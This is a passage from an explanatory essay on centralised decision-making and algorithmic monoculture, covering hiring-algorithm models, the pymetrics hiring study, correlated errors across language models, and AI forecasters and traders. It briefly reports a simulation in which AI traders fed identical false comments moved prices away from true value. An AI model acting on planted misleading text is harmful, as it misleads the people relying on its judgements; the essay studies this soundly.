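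Central action worked better against smallpox. The World Health Organization coordinated the campaign that eradicated the disease, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. A vaccine works in much the same way in every village, and smallpox leaves a visible rash, so central planners needed less local knowledge and could see where they had failed. Teams searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one, rather than relying on vaccination counts, which local staff could have inflated. In some countries they paid rewards to anyone who reported a case, whereas in Mao's China reporting bad news could end a career.

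Scott accepted that legibility has benefits. He praised the US Centers for Disease Control, whose network of reporting hospitals helped it recognize new diseases, including AIDS. He objected most strongly to central schemes that leave no room for practical knowledge or second thoughts.

### What would AI change?

Farrell and Shalizi regard large AI models as "social technologies", comparable to markets and bureaucracies. All of them help large numbers of people coordinate by compressing a complicated world into something simpler. A price compresses everything that affects the supply of tin, a government form compresses a family's circumstances, and a language model compresses a large body of text into statistical patterns. Compression always loses detail, and the loss can favour one group over another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let merchants trade wheat without inspecting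 it. But the owners of the grain stores could mix in just enough good wheat to lift a poor batch into a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold to them.

Statistical models usually handle rare cases worst, because training rewards good results on average. A human official who meets an odd case may rethink the rule, whereas an algorithm may apply it with misplaced confidence. Some of the research behind this argument dates from 2019, and current models may be much better at recognizing odd cases. But no model trained on the forest records of 1800 could have learned what repeated spruce crops do to the soil, because nobody had yet grown them on that scale.

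In *Socializing Data* (2022), the economist Diane Coyle similarly argues that machines have the advantage in routine work and in complicated but stable conditions, while human judgement is more valuable when the world changes unexpectedly. She is wary of what she calls "seeing rooms", where leaders watch society on screens that draw attention to the data and away from the people who decided what to measure. Chile's government attempted a computer-aided version in the early 1970s with Project Cybersyn, and Britain's set up a data-filled control room after the 2019 election.

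Coyle also expects the Soviet problem with targets to get worse, because machine learning systems will exploit a badly chosen target more effectively than any bureaucrat. Such systems need an explicit objective, which politicians often avoid giving. A council can house people without deciding whether need matters more than the likelihood of paying rent, but an automated system needs a weight for each. Citizens can challenge a published weight more easily than an unspoken habit, an advantage that Coyle does not stress.

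The best reply to Scott is that older states simplified because their clerks could not read everything, and AI can read far more. A ministry could study every builder's complaint about nails instead of one total in tonnes. Foresters could keep a record of every tree in a mixed wood without replanting it in rows. Farrell and Shalizi accept part of this case, since they expect language models to be remarkably good at connecting scattered records, such as paper files in a Nebraska field office and statistics held in Florida.

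AI could also give leaders information that does not pass through their subordinates. Meng and colleagues' formula used only weather, soil, land and population, and it explained 93 per cent of the variation in grain output in the years they fitted it to. By adding satellite images, a modern government could estimate a harvest without asking local officials, which would provide some of the redundancy that China lacked in 1959.

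More data would not remove officials' fear of reporting bad news. In 1959, China's provincial officials already knew about the famine. An engineer whose model predicted a failed harvest could quietly adjust the model rather than tell a leader who had punished the last person to bring bad news. Farrell and Shalizi expect officials to game AI assessments too, for example by having their staff write flattering documents for the system to read. Developers can also train a model to avoid politically sensitive subjects, as Chinese developers have done with the Tiananmen Square massacre.

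An AI system has no career to protect, so it might report bad news that an official would hide. But its owners decide what it may report and who sees the results. A harvest forecast sent only to Mao's office would have been easy to suppress. Sending it to newspapers and opposition politicians as well would have made that much harder, but China in 1959 had no free press or legal opposition.

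## Are outcomes worse when every firm uses the same algorithm?

China's grain planners could impose one formula on every province, and competing employers can become just as uniform by all buying the same hiring software. Even if the software ranks candidates more accurately than any firm can, the firms can all end up with slightly worse staff than if each had used its own ranking. The usual defence of the software, that it is more accurate than the managers it replaces, is therefore not always enough.

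### Two firms and three candidates

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to both firms, but neither can observe that worth directly.

1. Each firm chooses how to rank the candidates. It can make its own evaluation, independent of the other firm's, or use an algorithm that is available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's evaluation, but both firms get the same ranking from it.
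2. Chance decides which firm hires first.
3. That firm hires the top candidate on its ranking.
4. The other firm hires the highest candidate on its own ranking who is still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. In the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors that the paper uses, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. Let each wrongly ordered pair make a ranking 2 times less likely if the firm does its own evaluation, and 2.15 times less likely if it uses the algorithm. The firm's own ranking then has the best candidate on top 57 per cent of the time, and the shared one 59 per cent. On average, the person a firm hires is worth:

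| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 0.636 | 0.617 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the shared ranking, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore choose it and get 0.617 each, although they would have got 0.621 each if both had kept their own rankings.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. With the shared ranking, the first firm's hire is worth 0.733 on average, compared with 0.714 if each firm uses its own ranking. But the second firm has to take the next name on the same list, worth 0.500 on average, compared with 0.527 if the firms use separate rankings. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee hiring two people. After hiring its first choice, the committee may do better to meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh than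 to hire its original second choice.

They prove that this trap always exists at some level of accuracy if two conditions hold. When two equally accurate, independent rankings put different candidates first, each ranking's top candidate must be better, on average, than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm uses a less accurate ranking. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every model. Sharing a ranking makes no difference under one common pattern of random errors, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

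The trap may also exist only within a narrow range of accuracy. In the example above, the shared ranking must put the best candidate first between about 59.3 and 60.5 per cent of the time. Below that range, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would rather use its own ranking, and above it both firms gain from sharing. The loss in the example is less than 1 per cent. Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate a loss of about 4 per cent in another simple case, though losses can be much larger if a bad hire costs a firm more than the person produces. They also warn that firms may not notice such a loss, because it can occur without a sudden failure.

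### Many firms

Separate rankings can have a much bigger advantage when there are more firms. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a job market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each firm scores the applicants and makes offers to those above a cut-off, and applicants accept the offer they like best. When firms use different algorithms (polyculture), an applicant gets a separate score from each firm and needs only one of them to clear the cut-off to get an offer. When all firms use the same algorithm (monoculture), the applicant gets the same score from every firm.

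As the number of firms grows, firms that each make their own evaluations (polyculture) hire almost only the best applicants, provided that very large errors are rare enough. Firms that share one algorithm (monoculture) make just as many mistakes when there are 1,000 of them as when there are two. Polyculture can therefore lead to better hires overall even if each firm's own evaluation is much less accurate than the shared algorithm.

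The proviso about large errors is essential. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) shows that the result reverses when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are fairly common. Suppose half the applicants are strong, with a true worth of 10 points, the other half are weak, with a true worth of 0, and there are jobs for half of all applicants. Each evaluation adds a random error to the applicant's true worth. In the mild case, the error is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 points. In the heavy-tailed case, it exceeds 10 points in one evaluation out of 10, 1,000 points in one out of 1,000, and so on.

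| Evaluations of each applicant | Mild errors: strong hired | Mild errors: weak hired | Extreme errors: strong hired | Extreme errors: weak hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, shared by every firm | 75% | 25% | 91% | 9% |
| 10, all separate | 99.9% | 0.1% | 61% | 39% |
| 1,000, all separate | 100% | 0% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

With mild errors, each applicant's highest score from many firms is nearly 20 points above their worth, so the 10-point difference in worth decides who gets a job. With extreme errors and 1,000 firms, almost everyone gets at least one absurdly high score, so the 10-point difference hardly matters and hiring is close to a lottery. Separate evaluations therefore help when most firms misjudge applicants slightly, but they make outcomes worse when errors can be extreme, as when an applicant with a forged degree needs to fool only one firm in several hundred.

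Monoculture also has an advantage for applicants. Anyone who clears the cut-off at one firm clears it at all of them, so in the 2023 model everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. Sending more applications doesn't help under monoculture, whereas under polyculture each one is another chance of a high score. This matters for fairness because some people can afford to apply more widely than others. Peng and Garg cite figures from US college admissions in 2021–22, when students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

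### Rejected everywhere

A shared algorithm can harm individuals even if its decisions are good on average. Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one employer with an arbitrary rule, such as only interviewing people with purple shoelaces, does not usually wrong the people it turns away. But when one system replaces a thousand managers, its own arbitrary rules may shut someone it misjudges out of most of the jobs in a field. This can happen even if the system passes the standard fairness tests, because those tests mostly compare groups, and a system can treat two groups equally while repeatedly misjudging the same individuals.

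Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenization for cases where every system fails the same people, and propose a way to measure it. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the failures were independent. For example, if three employers each reject 40 per cent of applicants, one would expect all three to reject 6.4 per cent of applicants if their decisions were independent. If all three actually reject 16 per cent, the measure is 2.5.

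In their experiments, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples. The error rates were nearly identical, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would have missed the difference. Building on the same foundation model had mixed effects. Image models trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on a shared foundation model.

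*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) rejects the exclusion argument, even though Raghavan co-wrote the 2021 theorem. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, 10 of them will be left without one, whatever software the employers use. Employers that share a score have to set a lower cut-off to fill their posts. An applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the first firm's choice has left the pool and its runner-up now ranks first.

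Their small example has two firms and three candidates. If every ranking is equally likely, a given candidate comes last on the shared ranking, and so gets no job, in 2 of the 6 possible rankings. With separate rankings, the candidate gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one-third either way.

Hedden and Raghavan also doubt that monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole racial or other social group. Monoculture would be more likely to do this if every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom. If no algorithm did, a monoculture could not leave a whole group jobless, but an unlucky combination of different firms' rankings still could.

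This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture puts more people out of work, but it doesn't address who ends up jobless. In Peng and Garg's 2023 model, monoculture leaves the same number of people jobless, but more of them are people whom firms would have hired if they had known their true worth. The same people might also be jobless every year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain experience and qualifications, and that separate algorithms can also leave the same person jobless repeatedly. Their first point hardly applies to someone who can't gain experience because nobody will hire them.

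The number of opportunities is not always fixed, either. Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to lending because creditors have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. But a bank that refuses the boat owner can buy government bonds instead of lending the money to someone else. If every bank's model wrongly treats seasonal businesses as bad risks, the banks may make fewer loans in total.

### Evidence from 156 employers

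Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied outcomes for real job applicants who were all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Their data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's current employees in a role from random people in the pymetrics database. Applicants who scored below 0.5 were marked "do not recommend", and the employer was then very likely to reject them without a person looking at the application.

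This is a milder monoculture than the one in the theory, because most employers had their own models. Only 42 models served more than one company. But the models used largely the same game results, and applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, so one poor performance could affect nearly a year of applications.

The models rejected about 42 per cent of applications on average. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were recommended for none of them, as were 4 per cent of those who applied for ten. If the models' decisions had been independent, the expected figures would be roughly 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent. However, only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4 per cent is about 21 people. About 84 per cent of applicants applied only once, so there is no way to tell from their records whether a second model would have agreed with the first.

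It is also unclear how much of this agreement was mistaken. Applicants differ in ability, so two accurate models would tend to reject the same weak applicants even if the models had nothing in common. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compare their results with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, and rejections were about as scattered as independent decisions would produce. But the fictional applicants were designed to be equally appealing, which removed the main reason independent employers would agree. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the agreement at pymetrics came from having a single vendor.

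The study also tested whether applicants could have avoided rejection by applying elsewhere. At the researchers' request, pymetrics ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But real people apply for a limited range of jobs. When the researchers restricted the simulation to positions that similar applicants had applied for, people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1 per cent, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

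This test illustrates how much easier a central system can be to examine, since no researcher could ask 495 hiring managers to assess the same 939 people. Bommasani and colleagues also found possible racial discrimination in the records. Under US guidelines, regulators may investigate if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most successful group, and the gap is statistically significant. With all positions combined, no racial group fell below that threshold, as pymetrics had found in its own earlier analysis. But when the researchers checked each position separately, Black applicants fell below it in about 11 per cent of the positions with enough data. The researchers needed the vendor's permission to use its data, and they worry that their results will discourage other vendors from giving permission.

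### Putting the second opinions into one system

A central system can be an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several different models. Hedden and Raghavan compared three arrangements in simulations with 1,000 candidates, whose true worth followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate of a candidate's worth had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the plain monoculture, all firms used one estimate. In the polyculture, each firm had its own. In the ensemble, all firms used the average of the polyculture firms' estimates.

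The ensemble produced the best hires, the polyculture was a close second, and the plain monoculture was further behind. This held for every number of firms simulated, whether the firms hired one after another or all at once. The ensemble did better than the polyculture because each of its decisions uses every firm's estimate, while a firm in the polyculture uses only its own. With 25 firms, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.5 to 0.1. But the simulations assumed that errors were independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging would reduce the typical error only to 0.36.

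It is less clear that anyone would build or maintain such an ensemble. One firm might give candidates a personality test while another reads their social media pages, and Hedden and Raghavan note that each source may add too little to justify the cost of including it. If the separate judgements come from hiring managers, every manager has to assess every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automating the work.

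Firms would also be tempted to use a shared ensemble without contributing to it. Suppose 25 firms each contribute an evaluation. If one stops, the typical error rises only from 0.100 to 0.102, and that firm still benefits from the other 24 evaluations, so every firm has a reason to stop. A vendor could avoid this by running all 25 models itself and charging for the result, but it could also save money by dropping most of them, and its customers might not notice for years.

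### When firms can choose

Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage. If every rival relies on one algorithm, a firm can profit by looking for good candidates whom the algorithm has underrated. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that the "price of anarchy" is at most two, however many firms and algorithms there are. This means that when competing firms each choose for themselves and none can gain by switching, their total result is at least half the best they could achieve together. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.)

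The proof compares firms' hires in the best arrangement with their hires when each chooses for itself. When firms choose for themselves, some of the people a firm would hire in the best arrangement may already have gone to firms that chose earlier. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the firms already have at least that half, because they have hired them. Otherwise, more than half of the best total comes from people who are still available when the firm that would hire them chooses. Each firm could then expect to get at least its share of that amount by switching to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement. Since no firm can gain by switching, the firms together must already be getting at least half of the best total.

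Kleinberg and colleagues call the answer "rather reassuring". It rules out a collapse, but it allows firms to lose up to half of what they could have achieved, and some cases come close to that. The losses in the worked examples above are far smaller. The guarantee also depends on several assumptions:

- A candidate is worth the same to every firm, and never less than nothing. An employee who does more harm than good falls outside the model.
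- For any two candidates, a ranking is at least as likely to have them in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the others come. If an algorithm systematically underrates some kind of candidate, this can fail. The guarantee weakens as the bias grows, and with unlimited bias there is no guarantee at all.
- The best total is what firms could achieve with the rankings available to them. If they have dismissed the people who used to make separate evaluations, that total is itself lower, and a result close to it may still be worse than what they had before.

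The assumption about bias matters most for error correction. Random misjudgements satisfy it, but a harmful rule that everyone follows, such as the bank's rule about winter income, may violate it.

### Options that nobody tries

Perhaps the most compelling objection to monoculture, according to Hedden and Raghavan, is that it may lead to too little exploration. They study this with a two-armed bandit, a mathematical problem in which people arrive one at a time and choose between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far and learns nothing about the other.

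Suppose a bank can lend to boat owners or shopkeepers, and boat owners are in fact more reliable. In a sample of ten loans to each group, three boat owners default but only one shopkeeper does, so the bank now lends only to shopkeepers. The boat owners' record stays at 70 per cent repaid, however reliable they are, because they get no new loans. The bank will lend to them again only if the shopkeepers' record falls below 70 per cent.

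In the simulation, everyone in the monoculture saw all the earlier results. The polyculture consisted of separate groups that started with the same sample but then saw only their own results. After 1,000 choices, Hedden and Raghavan pooled all the data and checked whether the better option had the better record. This check failed more often in the monoculture, and failures in the polyculture became less frequent as the number of groups increased. They also prove that polyculture does better in this setting if the process runs long enough.

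Separate groups help because each has its own chance of getting a run of results that leads it to try the neglected option again. If each group had a 10 per cent chance of trying boat owners again, at least one group out of five would do so 41 per cent of the time. But the simulation counts a success when the pooled data favour the better option, and in real life somebody would have to pool the data. If five banks kept their records secret, they might together have enough evidence to correct the mistake without any of them knowing it.

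Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons why the problem may be smaller in practice. A central system can explore on purpose, for instance by raising the scores of options it has little data on. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already show users some results that the companies do not expect to be the best. Even without such a policy, a few people who ignore the recommendations or enjoy taking risks can generate enough information for everyone else.

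Hiring also forces some exploration, because two firms cannot hire the same person and most have to go further down the list. To test whether this was enough exploration, Hedden and Raghavan ran another simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Polyculture still made better hires than a plain monoculture, and its pooled results were better at identifying the best candidates. An ensemble that started with all the firms' information made much better hires than either, and identified the best candidates about as well as polyculture.

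Banks can choose not to lend to boat owners at all, so they do not have to go down the list in the same way. A bank that lends to them as an experiment bears any losses, while rivals that share its data learn the result for free. A vendor that serves every bank could spread the losses among them if they all agreed.

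## Do rival AI models make the same mistakes?

Rival suppliers can easily sell lending models that make mistakes about the same applicants, so a bank that buys a second model to check its first may not catch those mistakes.

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, found that in all eleven datasets they studied, rival AI products failed together more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. The products were sold between 2020 and 2022 by companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They recognized spoken commands, judged whether a review was positive, or read emotions from faces, with three products competing at each task. On one set of recordings, the three made mistakes 22, 26 and 47 per cent of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed on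 2.7 per cent of the recordings (0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472), but they failed together on 12.9 per cent.

Improvements did little for people whom every product failed, and a supplier that tracks only its own error rate cannot detect this. From 2020 to 2021, Amazon's system cut its errors on a set of 12,000 reviews by 303. But it made no net progress on the reviews that both rivals also got wrong, because it corrected 78 of them and started failing on 78 others. Across all the improvements in the study, cases that both rivals got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors available to correct, but an average of only 10 per cent of the corrections.

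### The same wrong answers

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined whether more than 350 language models make the same mistakes. They took most of their data from two public leaderboards, Helm and one run by the company Hugging Face, which rank models by their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Counting all agreement would have made accurate models look alike simply because they were often both right.

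| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if both models are well above average in accuracy (by one standard deviation) | 14 points | 5 points |

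The last two rows come from a statistical model that estimates each influence separately. On Helm, accuracy mattered far more than the supplier. On Hugging Face, the supplier mattered slightly more, and sharing a basic design added another 8 points. Accurate models may agree more partly because they get the easy questions right, so the questions they miss tend to have a tempting wrong answer.

A buyer cannot always tell which models are alike. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

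Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score real résumés against job descriptions, then imagined firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms all used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview. That share would fall to about 20 per cent if each firm used a different model, and to 0.3 per cent if the firms picked at random. Using different models would therefore leave far fewer applicants without an interview, but still about as many as if only five or six firms picked at random. Some of those left out were probably unsuitable for the job, and random selection would not be a sensible way to hire.

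Shared errors also weaken AI auditors. Suppose a bank has one model check another's answers, and both get the same 50 questions wrong. If they give the same wrong answer to 60 per cent of these, the auditor will mark 30 wrong answers as correct. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

### Do better models agree more?

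If more capable models agree more often, rival suppliers will offer less independent judgement as their products improve. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether agreement rises with ability, using seven models and 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, along with recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, then measured how closely the remainder matched each other model's. Pairs with higher scores on general ability tests matched more closely, while sharing a supplier made no significant difference. Averaging any number of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single one, roughly what averaging two independent judges would leave.

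The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because each of the seven models appears in six of them. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to a price trend, so two models may match closely because they share a good idea rather than a fault.

Whether agreement among AI traders does harm depends on the information they receive. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues replaced traders who bought and sold at random with AI traders, and the price tracked the true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. They then gave every AI trader the same eight comments each round, all falsely claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and value was then five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models in this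 test, moved the price in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral. However, each market contained only one AI model, so the test is better evidence about copies of one model than about a mixture of rivals.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin and colleagues, 2026) found that mixing different models does help, lowering the correlation in its markets from 0.68 to 0.40. By the formula for the effective number of decision-makers, that raises the most a large group can be worth from about 1.5 independent judges to 2.5. The paper traces much of the similarity between models to preference optimization, a late stage of training that steers a model towards preferred answers. In controlled comparisons, this stage raised the correlation between models by 0.24 to 0.46.

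A test of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates gave a similar result. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers were worth about 1.65 independent ones, according to *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). Errors were not detectably more alike between models from the same family than between models from different families.

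One result suggests the opposite. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) compared 12 models on common-sense reasoning and found that failures overlapped most among the weaker open models and least for Claude Opus 4.7. But this overlap rises automatically as models fail more often. If two independent models each fail 80 per cent of the time, both will fail on two-thirds of the questions that either gets wrong, but that share drops to a ninth if they each fail 20 per cent of the time.

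### Hard questions or shared faults?

Kim and colleagues calculate chance agreement as if all wrong options were equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70 per cent of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15 per cent each. When two models both err, independently of each other, they will choose the same wrong option 54 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²), not far below the 60 per cent on Helm. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses other models' answers to estimate how likely each wrong option is to be chosen, and counts only agreement beyond what those estimates predict.

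Differences in difficulty between cases cause a related problem. Suppose two lending models judge 100 applications from people who would repay. Each model wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the 80 easy applications and 60 per cent of the 20 hard ones. Within each group, the two models' errors are independent.

| | 80 easy applications | 20 hard applications | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals by each model | 8 | 12 | 20 |
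| Wrong refusals by both, on average | 0.8 | 7.2 | 8 |

An analyst who knows only that each model is wrong on 20 per cent of the 100 applications would expect both to be wrong on 4 (100 × 0.2 × 0.2). The actual number is 8, which gives a correlation of 0.25 and looks like a shared fault. But once the analyst separates easy applications from hard ones, the expected number is also 8, so the differences in difficulty account for the overlap. If both models had been wrong on 12 applications, the extra 4 would suggest that they had something else in common.

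Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, made this kind of adjustment for 395 models and 27,842 questions. Before the adjustment, the median pair of models scored 0.498 on a measure of agreement that already allows for each model's accuracy, where zero means no more agreement than chance. Afterwards, the median correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, which is practically zero. These are different measures, so the size of the drop means little. In a separate test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, a small correlation of 0.068 remained after the adjustment. Only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs in the larger comparison had answered enough of the same questions to be included, and outsiders cannot repeat the whole analysis from the data Zinner has published.

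*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) provides a stronger test because it reanalyses the leaderboards Kim and colleagues used. Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. After adjusting for question difficulty, most of the excess correlation shrank, and some of it became slightly negative.

Adjusting for the difficulty of questions can hide the shared mistakes it is meant to reveal. Analysts can't look up how hard a question is, so they usually infer it from how many models get the question wrong, and a mistake that every model makes will make the question look hard. For example, if every lending model treats a winter without income as a sign of default, boat owners' applications will look hard to judge, although a lending officer in the harbour would find them easy.

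Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by first analysing only OpenAI's models, which appeared almost uncorrelated even though they probably have similar designs and training. As they added other companies' models to the comparison, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared, because the added models sometimes succeeded where all of OpenAI's had failed. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement.

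They conclude that the Helm data are not enough to tell whether the models share faults or just struggle with the same questions. They think there is some real monoculture among the Hugging Face models, which come from a wider range of developers. Those models fell into two groups that seemed to reflect who had built them, and different strengths in different subjects did not explain the split. Zinner, by contrast, found almost no match between the models that fail together and the companies that made them.

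### When difficulty still does harm

In the example above, the second bank repeats 8 of the first bank's 20 mistakes, twice as many as it would if all the applications were equally hard. An applicant whom both banks wrongly refuse loses the loan whatever the reason, so Toups and colleagues argue that difficulty does not reduce the harm of being failed by every system. They add that difficulty cannot easily explain all of their results, since about a quarter of their cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as the average.

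The cause does affect which remedy works. If hard applications merely make each model unreliable, someone with a hard application who tries five banks has an 8 per cent chance of being wrongly refused by all of them (0.6⁵). If the models share a rule against winter income, a boat owner can apply to fifty banks and be refused by every one. Combining models into one vote helps less than applying to several banks. A majority vote of three independent models would wrongly refuse 3 per cent of the easy applications, down from 10, but 65 per cent of the hard ones, up from 60.

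Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) studied 67 frontier models. All the models in one comparison were wrong on 3.0 per cent of a set of difficult questions, while a standard statistical model that used only the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.5 per cent. The gap was larger on an easier mixture of questions, and it persisted when the comparison included only one model per supplier. These figures rest on a handful of questions, but the rate at which all the models fail matters more than the average correlation to someone whom every bank has turned down.

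People can sometimes correctly judge cases that all the models get wrong. In one of Toups and colleagues' datasets, ten people had labelled each face. All three products failed more often on faces that the people disagreed about, but they also all failed on some faces that nearly everyone labelled the same way.

### Forecasts and the people who read them

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that three AI models tended to make similar forecasting errors. Spiro gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Shared errors could spread further if people adopt them.

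Much of this correlation could arise without any shared bias, because Spiro subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and pick probabilities independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the answer to half the questions turns out to be yes. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / 0.29, or 0.86. Averaging their forecasts would achieve little, but only because both forecasters are ignorant. All three models overestimated how often the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common bias.

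Spiro tested whether AI errors had spread to human forecasters by examining 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they were also moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no significant AI influence. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT had been available for only about two months, so it provides little evidence about forecasters who use AI every day.

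Metaculus users also had good reason not to copy the models' forecasts. Their own combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, about half that of the best model. A manager without such a record of accuracy might defer to a model more readily.

Spiro suggests that the models learned their biases from people. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters were most inclined to overestimate on largely the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though this compares only five topics. If Spiro is right, a person who asks an AI model for a second opinion may get an answer that shares their own bias.

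### From test questions to people's cases

Leaderboard questions have known answers, but even a perfect judge could not be certain whether a boat owner will repay a loan. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that question-and-answer tests cannot measure how well a model handles such uncertainty. Two lending models might agree on law exam questions but disagree about loans to seasonal businesses, or the reverse.

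Gorecki and Hardt (2025) came closer to these decisions in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, which gave 50 language models six prediction tasks. They tested two opposite fears: that all models behave alike, so a person rejected by one has nowhere else to go, and that equally accurate models disagree so much that a person's outcome depends on which one a firm buys. They found some support for both. The models were similar, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Even rewording one model's instructions produced some variety in its answers, which suggests that two banks using the same model may not always give the same answer.

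Loan and hiring decisions can rarely be checked against a known correct answer. The hiring records that Bommasani and colleagues studied didn't include correct answers, and a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. For applicants whom two models both reject, the bank could estimate this by lending to a random sample of them and seeing how many repay.

Benefit decisions are more like test questions, since the law often determines who qualifies. But the models may all receive the same faulty record. If a tax office has entered someone's yearly income as monthly income, three excellent models from different suppliers will all produce the same wrong payment. Zinner treats shared inputs as a separate reason models fail together, and a leaderboard cannot detect this problem if it gives every model correct information.

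Medicine is the best place to make a direct comparison, because a later test can often show who was right. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsies to determine which were malignant. Both pairs were right together and wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and this effect was stronger for the dermatologists. Replacing the two doctors with two rival models might therefore make a second opinion more independent. But the models' results varied with skin tone. For patients with the darkest skin, both models were wrong 8.2 percentage points more often than independent models would have been, while for those with the lightest skin they were both wrong 1.5 points less often. A hospital that relied on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes would therefore protect patients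 with dark skin least. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind.

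## Would AI investors all sell at once?

Investors' mistakes can spread, because each sale may lower the price, and a lower price may prompt other investors to sell. This doesn't happen when every bank wrongly refuses the same boat owner, since the mistake doesn't spread to other borrowers. If AI systems made investors act more alike, a small error could cause a market-wide fall before anyone had time to correct it. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, because few AI agents yet manage money by themselves, but older automated systems have sold together in real markets.

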